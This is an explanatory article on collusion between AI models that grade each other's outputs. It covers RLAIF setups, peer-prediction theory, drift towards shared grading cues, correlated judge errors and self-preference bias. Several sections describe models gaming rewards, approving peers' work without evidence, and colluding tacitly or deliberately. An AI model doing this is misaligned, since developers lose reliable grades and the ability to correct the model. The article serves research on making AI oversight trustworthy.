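# Collusion between AI models that grade each other's outputs

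## What does it mean for two models to grade each other, and when is it collusion?

In mutual grading, each of two machine-learning systems helps set the reward that trains the other. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, use it to train on far more work than people can grade. However, both systems can earn high grades by settling into a shared habit of writing and grading that has little to do with whether the work is good. Once such a habit is stable, it amounts to collusion. Ordinary training can produce it even if neither system has any plan.

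### How a grade trains a model

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning, the model (called the "policy" in the technical literature) typically answers the same prompt several times, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about how good an answer is, so if a wrong answer scores well, training makes answers like it more common.

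The safest source of reward is ground truth, meaning a correct answer or label from outside the system. A short program can compare a model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, and a test suite can run a model's code. Where no such check exists, developers can ask people or another language model to grade the output. A model that grades is called a judge, or a verifier if its task is to decide whether an answer is correct. Training on a judge's grades is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the simplest form uses a frozen judge, whose weights never change.

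Developers often add a brake. They keep a copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and charge the model in training for moving away from it. This charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

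where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. A large $\beta$ keeps the model's writing close to where it began, which protects readable prose and protects old mistakes too. With $\beta$ near zero the model can move to whatever the grader rewards.

### Why developers let models do the marking

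Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give the usual two reasons for using models as graders: human feedback does not scale, and automatic checkers tend to cover one narrow domain each. Long tasks make the first problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent's single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which nobody can read quickly enough to supply a reward. They add that even programming, a common example of a checkable task, has parts that no test measures, such as whether another engineer could maintain the code.

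Money could in principle buy more labels for everyday tasks. It helps less with the problem Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) raise in *Co-RL*, that labels become scarcer as models' reasoning approaches or exceeds what people can reliably evaluate. On such tasks, another model may be the only grader available.

### Five ways to arrange the grading

The most symmetrical arrangement is a pair of peers. In the method of Yang and colleagues, two models with separate weights, A and B, each answer the same unlabelled question several times. Each model's most frequent answer becomes the answer key for the other. Suppose A attempts an equation eight times and gets 12 on five of them. Every attempt by B that ends in 12 then earns a reward of 1, and an attempt that ends in 14 earns 0, even if 14 is correct. The method still improved the starting models by 3.0 to 7.9 per cent on average across seven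 benchmarks, without any labels in training. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) used three models that answer questions about images. The models rated one another's answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and coherence, then trained on the best- and worst-rated answers. Their average score on fifteen outside benchmarks rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

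Two models can also train together, one as a generator and the other as a verifier. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a system that alternates between the two. The generator writes a maths solution in steps, and the verifier marks each step correct or incorrect. If the verifier passes five steps of a six-step solution and fails one, the generator gains one-sixth for each step passed and loses one-sixth for the step failed. It also receives a separate reward if the final answer is correct. The verifier is rewarded when its overall verdict matches whether the final answer is actually correct, so the grades are tied to a check outside the pair. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a similar alternation for mathematical proofs, but with a weaker outside check. As proofs get harder to check, the system spends more computation on verification and labels them automatically, so that the verifier can keep improving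 without human annotation.

One model can also fill both roles. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist, has the model write an answer, and then has the same model grade the answer item by item. An item might be "exactly three bullet points", and an answer that passes two of three items scores two-thirds. Because the same weights write and grade the answers, changing them can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grading more lenient, and nothing in ordinary training favours better answers over lenient grading. Rentschler and Roberts used a simpler version in which the reward depends on the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Both teams saw accuracy collapse in runs where nothing kept the grading stable.

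In the writer-and-reader arrangement the grade is a test of communication. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A writer model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a reader model tries to rebuild the activation from the passage alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this a round trip. The writer's reward is

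$$r = -\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the reader's reconstruction, so a smaller error means a higher reward. Nothing in the formula asks for readable English, or even for words whose meaning relates to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a suitable starting point, with both models first trained on ordinary summaries, together with a KL penalty, sufficed to keep the passages readable.

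Finally, two opponents can argue before a third model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, a model called Alice solves a maths problem, an opponent called Bob argues that the solution is wrong, and a frozen judge votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format, so neither player gains by going easy on the other. They still influence each other's rewards, because Bob's critique is part of what the judge reads.

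### Partner score and independent score

In each of these arrangements, a system gets a partner score for its output from the system it trains or works with. That output could also get an independent score, from ground truth or from a grader that took no part in the pair's training. In the writer-and-reader case, the reconstruction error gives the partner score, and an independent score might come from asking an outsider to use the same passage.

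The working definition of collusion is a partner score that rises while the independent score stays flat or falls. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for a pair of models that answer maths questions.

| Training stage (invented data) | Partner score | Accuracy against ground truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
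| 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Up to stage 2, the pair is learning some mathematics. The partner score is higher than accuracy, but both rise, and a developer might reasonably attribute the 0.08 gap to a slightly lenient grader. After stage 2, the partner score rises another 0.21 while accuracy falls 0.11, which meets the definition of collusion. A developer who can see only the partner score would continue training and then choose the stage 4 model, the worst of the four. Kenton and colleagues point out that without labels, there is no way to identify the best moment to stop training.

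How the gap between grades and actual quality changes over time matters more than its size at any one point. A grader that adds 0.10 to every mark is lenient, but this gives the generator no reason to change its answers. If the grader gives some answers more unearned credit than others, training pushes the generator towards those answers.

The same gap can open when the grader is fixed. In an experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained against a flawed verifier while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. After 150 training steps, the flawed verifier reported a reward of 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the same starting model was trained on the exact checker's scores instead, it rose to an average of 0.871. This is usually called reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward signal, because only the model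 being graded was learning. In mutual grading, the grader can also change, becoming more likely to approve whatever the generator already produces.

Developers who have no ground truth need some other independent score, and they commonly use a panel of outside models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs on medical and science questions in which the score from a weak training verifier rose sharply while the score from a reference panel improved much less and levelled off. A separate medical benchmark supported the panel's scores. On it, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The panel was useful there because it did not share too many of the weak verifier's mistakes, but other panels might.

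### Honest error, drift and deliberate collusion

A single row of the table, such as 0.95 against 0.55, is not enough to identify the cause. At least three different processes can produce it, and they require different remedies.

Correlated honest error requires no relationship between the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give one-third. A judge with the same misconception as the model it grades will therefore mark the mistake as correct without any collusion. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as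 2.18 independent ones. These shared errors are present at the first comparison, before either model has learned anything from the other, so they would appear in the invented table as a gap at stage 1.

Drift is a gradual movement towards a private convention, a shared habit that raises partner scores but fails with outsiders. It happens because the habit earns reward, and neither system has to intend it. The agents in *PROVE* (2026) are supposed to approve a peer's work only when they have evidence for it, but their feedback depends on whether the work was correct, which it was in 87 per cent of episodes. Approving without evidence therefore earns more reward, and the agents come to do it over a long interaction, though never in the first episode. Drift can also start from honest errors. Yang and colleagues warn that two very similar peers risk repeatedly rewarding each other for the same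 wrong answers, so they prefer to pair models from different families.

Deliberate collusion is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) finds no universal definition, but says the word usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Economists separate explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. This distinction is harder to apply to AI systems, which may communicate in ways that people do not recognise. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites a borderline case from 2024 work on pricing, in which language-model agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

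Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, study groups of agents that share a task, some of which form a coalition with a goal of its own. They avoid the question of motive by measuring damage. If $F$ is the objective the designers intended, a coalition counts as collusive when

$$F(\text{normal outcome}) - F(\text{outcome with the coalition}) \geq \Delta$$

for some chosen threshold $\Delta > 0$. They also read the agents' messages, and the two kinds of evidence often disagree. Some agents planned to collude in text and then took actions that did no such thing. The messages can be hard to interpret as well. One that Nakamura and colleagues present as an example of unprompted collusion, sent over a private channel, proposes to split up the chores according to skill and avoid duplicated work, which in most offices would pass for good manners. A falling objective or a widening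 gap between scores can establish that a group of models is failing at its task. To call the failure deliberate takes further evidence, such as a hidden goal or a plan that the models go on to carry out.

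## Why can mutual grading pay more for agreement than for truth?

Economists and computer scientists worked on this problem before language models existed, for classrooms and crowdsourcing sites where people grade work that nobody else has time to check. Their scoring rules, called peer prediction, reward a report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports, without using any ground truth. A small game with two graders shows why agreement can earn a higher reward than truth, and why the obvious fix only partly works.

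### A game with two graders

Suppose two graders judge the same series of short essays, half of them good and half bad. A grader who reads carefully judges an essay correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the two graders make their mistakes independently. Each reports "good" or "bad" and earns 1 if the reports match and 0 if they differ.

Suppose two graders label essays "good" or "bad" and are rewarded each time they agree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, honest graders agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the essays, counting those they both get right and those they both get wrong. If both instead call every essay "good", they always agree and earn about 47% more reward, even though their grades contain no information about the essays.

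Honest grading is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither grader gains by changing alone. A grader who has judged an essay to be good knows that an honest partner will say "good" with probability 0.68, so "good" is the better report. But saying "good" to everything is also an equilibrium, though an uninformative one. If one grader does this, the other earns 1 by doing the same and 0.5 by grading honestly. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two graders, one item and two possible judgements. They proved that any rule that uses only the two reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

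### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

The proof covers a single item. With many items, a designer can compare how often the graders agree on the same essay with how often their grades match on different essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built a payment on this comparison. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{pay} = \mathbf{1}[a_k = b_k] - \mathbf{1}[a_l = b_m]$$

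where $a$ and $b$ are the two graders' reports, $k$ is an essay both have graded, and $l$ and $m$ are two other, different essays. Each bracket counts 1 if the reports inside it match and 0 otherwise.

Grades on different essays are unrelated, so two honest graders match on them half the time. Honest grading now earns the match rate on the same essay minus the match rate on different essays, or $0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18$. Graders who always say "good" match every time, whether the essays are the same or different, so they earn $1 - 1 = 0$. Graders who each toss a private coin also earn 0.

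If graders are right with probability $p$ and a share $g$ of the essays is good, honest grading earns on average

$$2(2p-1)^2 \, g(1-g)$$

per essay. (The last line of the derivation in Dasgupta and Ghosh lacks the factor of 2, which makes no difference to their argument.) Pay rises with accuracy, so careful reading is worth some effort. It also shrinks as the essays become more alike in quality. When 95 per cent of them are good, the same graders earn only 0.034. A generator that improves in training would therefore reduce the reward for checking its work carefully.

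Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under this payment, no other equilibrium pays the graders more than careful, honest grading. They assume that the items are statistically alike and, in a footnote, that graders do not know who their co-raters are and so cannot collude. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers on a crowdsourcing site, but it poorly describes two models in training, where each adapts to the same partner for thousands of steps.

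Scales with more than two marks need a further correction. On a five-point scale, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 can reasonably expect the partner to give it a 1 or a 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves either mark. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The simple correction above was safe from such merging on about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and on none of those with four or five. Their own rule, Correlated Agreement, removes the reason to merge marks by counting two marks as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. When the only marks are "good" and "bad", it is the same as the simple correction.

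### Swapped labels and shared cues

The correction defeats graders who ignore the items. It does much less against graders who respond to the items in an unintended way.

| What both graders do | Matches on the same essay | Matches on different essays | Corrected pay | Correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
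| Toss private coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Swap "good" and "bad" | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Grade by a shared cue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

If both graders read carefully and then report the opposite of what they find, they match just as often as honest graders and earn the same 0.18. Refining the formula helps little. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that a large class of payment rules cannot guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than swapping the labels. They also argue that people are unlikely to swap, because it takes extreme coordination. A grader who swaps alone matches an honest partner on only 32 per cent of essays, and both then earn −0.18. Two language models that start out using "good" in its ordinary sense would have to take that loss before reaching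 a joint swap that pays no more than honesty. A few essays of known quality would also expose the swap immediately.

The shared cue is more dangerous because it earns graders more. Suppose half the essays are long, half are short, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two graders who call the long ones good and the short ones bad always agree on the same essay, and their grades for different essays match half the time. They each earn $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$, nearly three times what honest graders earn. This is also an equilibrium, because a grader who switches to honest grading while the other still grades by length matches only by chance and earns 0.

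Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and suggest syllables per word and the colour of an image's top-left pixel as other possible cues. They note that a cue does no harm if the best possible score from it is lower than the score from honest grading, but few cues meet that condition in this game. Grading by a feature that both graders can read without error, and that appears in a share $q$ of the essays, earns $2q(1-q)$. This is 0.18 at $q = 0.1$, so any such feature found in more than a tenth and fewer than nine-tenths of the essays earns a higher score than honest grading. More accurate graders would narrow the gap, but honest grading would match the 0.50 earned by grading by length only if the graders never made a mistake.

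### Why a formula based on reports alone cannot rule this out

The trouble does not come from this particular correction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that every payment rule of a certain broad kind has the same weakness. They make three assumptions:

- The rule computes rewards from the graders' reports alone, without access to ground truth.
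- The designer does not know the probability distribution of what the graders observe, and the rule must work for any group of three or more.
- The graders can observe at least two things about each item, and under the rule they could report either of them in equilibrium.

The last assumption is unusual because, in most earlier work, each grader had only a single private impression of each item and so had nothing else to coordinate on. Gao and colleagues point out that a student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and that a restaurant reviewer can judge the decor without eating there.

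For any rule that fits these assumptions, there is some situation in which honest grading is not the best equilibrium for all the graders. The proof swaps the roles of two signals, which are things that graders observe about an item. Suppose graders could report either signal under the rule, and reporting the first earns at least as much reward as reporting the second. In some set of essays, length could behave statistically like the first signal and quality like the second. The rule uses only the graders' "good" and "bad" reports, which don't show whether the graders judged length or quality. Grading by length must therefore earn at least as much reward as grading by quality. The rule's designer can't guarantee that quality will be the better-rewarded signal.

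The result is stronger when honest grading takes more effort than the alternative. Suppose that graders can judge an essay's formality exactly as consistently as its quality, so that reporting either earns 0.18. If judging quality takes effort worth 0.05 and judging formality takes none, honest graders net only 0.13, and everyone would be better off grading formality. Gao and colleagues use this kind of example to show that, for every such rule, there is a situation in which all the graders prefer some other equilibrium to the honest one. Even a designer who knew the exact distribution of quality judgements could not recognise the formality grades, because they have the same distribution.

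The theorem shows only that each rule fails in at least one situation. Honest grading can still earn the highest reward if graders perceive no other cue more consistently than quality. The theorem also no longer applies once the designer has trusted grades for some of the items, and the second half of the 2016 paper covers such spot checks.

### From the best-paid equilibrium to the one that training finds

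These results compare the payoffs of different equilibria, but they don't show whether graders would reach the one with the highest payoff. The evidence is mixed for both people and trained models. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on an uninformative equilibrium. Yang and colleagues trained two models on each other's answers, and both improved, even though they could have earned full marks by giving the same answer to every question. But accuracy collapsed in some of Rentschler and Roberts's self-grading runs.

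Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, takes small steps towards whatever earned more in the latest batch. It doesn't compare equilibria, so where training starts can matter more than which equilibrium earns more. Suppose a large population of graders plays the game, paired at random under the corrected payment, and strategies that earn more become more common. A share $x$ grades honestly and the rest grade by length. An honest grader earns 0.18 with an honest partner and 0 otherwise, for an average of $0.18x$. A length grader averages $0.50(1-x)$. Honest graders earn more whenever $x$ is above $0.50/0.68$, or about 74 per cent. A population that starts out 90 per cent honest will become more honest, even though everyone would earn more if they all switched to grading by length.

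Under plain agreement, the same 74 per cent threshold separates honest graders from those who always say "good". With the correction, always saying "good" earns nothing against any partner, so honesty spreads from any starting share. Victor Shnayder and others reached a similar conclusion in a separate 2016 study of such populations. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) summarises their finding: the useful equilibria were more robust under rules that compare several items than under plain agreement.

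### What is known about graders that learn

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) replaces the population with two graders who learn from experience. In every round, each grader can report honestly, report the opposite, always say "good" or always say "bad". The graders receive the corrected payment, with the partner's previous grade as the comparison across items.

A common minimum standard for a learning algorithm is "no regret", which means that over a long run its average reward is about as high as that of the best single option in hindsight. Feng and colleagues proved that, for any rule whose rewards depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret algorithms do not settle on honest reporting. In their counterexample, the graders collude by committing in advance to a sequence of grades that ignores the items. The sequence meets the no-regret standard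 because it is chosen so that no single option would have done appreciably better.

They also found a narrower family of algorithms that does lead to honesty. These algorithms keep a running total of what each option would have earned and choose using only those totals. As the leading option's lead grows, the chance of choosing any other option has to fall quickly enough. Versions of some standard methods qualify, including multiplicative weights, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its total.

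The proof depends on how the totals behave. "Always good" gains 1 if the partner says "good" now and loses 1 if the partner said "good" in the previous round. These gains and losses cancel over time, so the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honest and opposite reporting add up to zero, so one rises as the other falls. If one grader is honest and the other reports the opposite, both lose on average, and eventually one of them changes. Once both have a large total for honesty, each reports honestly more often, which raises the other's total further. In the essay game, the total for honesty grows by about 0.18 a round.

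The same feedback can also lead graders to consistently report the opposite of what they observe. Feng and colleagues count this as success too, because no one can tell it apart from truthful reporting using the reports alone. The essay game satisfies the theorem's assumptions about signals, but the probabilities in their simulations do not, so only the proof supports the theorem.

For language models, the larger limitation is the list of options, which doesn't include "grade by length". If it did, a fifth total could grow by about 0.50 a round once both graders had begun to use that option, and the theorem doesn't guarantee which total would end up largest. A neural network also doesn't keep a separate total for each option. One set of weights produces all its grades, so an update that strengthens one habit can change the others.

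### Small steps towards a cue

A network can also adopt a habit gradually, which none of the four options allows. Frongillo and colleagues study graders who can do this. Each grader forms a numerical impression of an essay, which is the essay's true quality plus a private error. Quality and error are both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The grader says "good" if the impression is above a pass mark.

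Suppose graders are paid simply for agreeing, and the pass mark is 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "good". But part of any high impression is luck, so the partner's impression will on average be only half as high. The chance that it exceeds 0.1 is about 0.48, so "bad" is more likely to match the partner's report. In this model, the best reply to any pass mark is to use one twice as far from zero. If graders move a little towards their best reply at each step, the pass mark drifts from 0.1 to 0.2 and beyond, until everyone says "bad" to everything. This drift requires no planning, only a pass mark that starts slightly away from zero.

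The correction reverses this movement. The best reply to a pass mark of 0.1 becomes about 0.027, and the graders' pass marks return to zero from any finite starting point. But the designer loses control of the standard, because half the essays must now fail whatever their quality. Frongillo and colleagues recover some of that control by collecting grades on a finer scale and converting them to "good" and "bad" afterwards.

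They leave shared cues out of the model, although they remark that grading by something like an essay's first word seems impossible to rule out completely. Adding a cue takes one line of algebra. Let $c$ be an essay's length compared with the average, unrelated to quality and identical for both graders. Suppose the partner's judgement leans slightly on length, so that the partner says "good" when $x' + kc > 0$, where $x'$ is the partner's impression and $k$ is a small number. A grader with impression $x$ expects $x'$ to be about $x/2$. The best reply is to say "good" when

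$$\frac{x}{2} + kc > 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x + 2kc > 0$$

The weight on length has doubled. The correction doesn't prevent this, because the partner still grades half of all essays "good" and the amount subtracted is 0.50 whichever grade a model gives. If the partner then responds in the same way, the weight doubles again.

Honest graders were protected in the population game because a grader could use length only by ignoring quality entirely, which lowered its reward when most of its partners were honest. That protection disappears when a grader can lean a little on length, because it loses very little by doing so, and if the pair already shares any lean, a slightly larger one increases its reward. Language models probably start with shared leanings of this kind, since Kim and colleagues found that they often choose the same wrong answer. A KL penalty can keep a small lean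 from growing if it is strong enough to outweigh the extra reward.

More accurate graders slow the process. If the correlation between the two graders' impressions of quality is 0.9 instead of 0.5, each full reply multiplies the weight on length by 1.11 instead of 2. The weight shrinks only if the graders agree more closely on quality than on the cue. This is hard to achieve when the cue is length, because two models can count words almost identically and still disagree about whether a proof is correct.

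## When does agreement between two models show that they are right?

A developer without ground truth may want to use agreement between two models as evidence that their verdict is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate each model is and on whether the two make their mistakes independently.

### What correlated errors do to agreement

Suppose two models each call an essay "good" or "bad", and each is wrong with probability $e$. Let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one model makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. From the definition of correlation,

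$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $2(1-r)\,e(1-e)$. In all other cases they agree, so the share of agreements that are wrong is

$$\frac{e^2 + r\,e(1-e)}{1 - 2(1-r)\,e(1-e)}$$

For two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Error correlation $r$ | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreements that are wrong |
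|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 68.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 77.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 87.2% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% |

If two models' errors are independent, their agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the models agree more often, but their agreement reduces the chance of a mistake much less. At a correlation of 1, agreement does not reduce it at all.

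The formula assumes that an answer can be wrong in only one way. On a multiple-choice question, two mistaken models may pick different wrong options, so agreement is more informative. If they pick the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, the 15.6 per cent in the table falls to 10.0 per cent. It falls less when one wrong option is especially tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, which would put the figure at about 14 per cent. On that benchmark, a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

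Training on agreement makes this worse. Two models that start with independent errors and agree 68 per cent of the time can reach 87.2 per cent either by cutting their error rate from 20 per cent to 6.9 per cent or by making as many mistakes as before and raising the correlation $r$ to 0.6. Both earn the same reward, so training will tend to raise $r$ wherever a shared habit is easier to learn than the right answer. A correlation that the developer measured before training will then understate the problem.

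### When agreement is good evidence

Machine-learning researchers have known since the 1990s that agreement can sometimes substitute for labels. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell sorted university web pages into course home pages and everything else. One classifier used only the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links to it. Both were first trained on a few labelled pages, then each labelled more pages to train the other.

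Blum and Mitchell proved that this kind of training can succeed if the starting point is at least slightly informative and the two views are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether a page is a course home page, knowing the words on it doesn't help you predict the words in the links. The two learners then have no misleading feature in common, so only the true category can make them agree more often than chance.

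Sanjoy Dasgupta, Michael Littman and David McAllester turned this into a bound on error in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). In the simplest case, with two labels, a learner's error rate can be no higher than the rate at which the two learners disagree. It is easy to see why if both have the same error rate $e$ on each label. Independent learners disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is at least $e$ whenever $e$ is no more than one-half. A developer who observes a disagreement rate $d$ can even solve for the error rate:

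$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If the learners disagree on 32 per cent of examples, we can infer without any labels that each is wrong on 20 per cent.

The bound excludes learners that give nearly everything the same label. Like peer prediction, it also cannot distinguish an accurate pair of learners from a pair that has swapped the labels, because learners that are wrong 80 per cent of the time disagree on 32 per cent of examples, the same share as learners that are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

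Language models don't meet the central condition, which is that their errors are independent. Two models that grade the same essay read the same words, so any independence has to come from differences in their weights, and developers train those weights on overlapping text with similar methods. Both models can therefore learn the same misconception from the web, or the same bias toward long answers. If each model misgrades 20 per cent of essays and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they disagree on only 12.8 per cent of essays. A developer who assumed independence would calculate from that disagreement that each model's error rate was 6.9 per cent.

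Hard questions can also lead models with little else in common to err on the same items, but difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares a panel's actual accuracy with a simulation in which the judges err independently. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulated panel scored about 94 per cent and the real one 72 per cent. Difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, accounted for between 7 and 14 per cent of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors were independent.

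### How correlated current models are

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured error correlation for judges that pick the better of two responses, a task with only one way to be wrong. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 per cent accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, with an error correlation of 0.56. With those figures, the formula gives about 5.1 per cent of agreements between two such judges as wrong, compared with 0.8 per cent if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy was 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60, so about a quarter of agreements would be wrong.

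Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake on those items. Hossain and colleagues checked this for ten weaker judges by flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. Among the three strongest judges, each pair appears to be wrong together on roughly 4.8 per cent of RewardBench items. If 2 per cent of the labels were mistaken and the judges were right about those items, that would explain about two-fifths of their apparent shared errors.

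Even so, several datasets point towards higher correlation among better models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure of similarity

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For definite choices between two options by equally accurate models, this is the same number as $r$. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in three datasets, after allowing for shared developers and, where they had the information, shared architecture.

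*Co-RL* favors pairing models from different families, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data with a panel of 21 judge configurations, error correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a much smaller difference, and its most correlated pair, at 0.60, came from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier judges, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between judges from different companies.

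Pairing a model with a weaker one may make their errors more independent. On the same test, frontier judges and small open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of six frontier and five small judges scored 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

These correlations come from models that had not trained on each other's verdicts. Hossain and colleagues ran a small training experiment, in which the average correlation among judges from three open-weight models fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. However, each model trained separately and was not rewarded for matching the others, so we can't tell from this result what mutual grading would do.

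### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to the judges' own, using nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure similarity, and the judges marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones.

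All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks remained, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

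Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. This fits the logic of co-training, in which a partner helps by supplying information the learner lacks.

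### Judges that favour themselves

The most similar judge a model can have is another copy of itself. A judge may often pick its own answer because that answer is better, not because the judge is biased. To separate the two, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

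Each of the twenty models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, seeing every pair in both orders. A model's bias score is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline, which is the share in which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, choosing its own answer both times in 74 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229.

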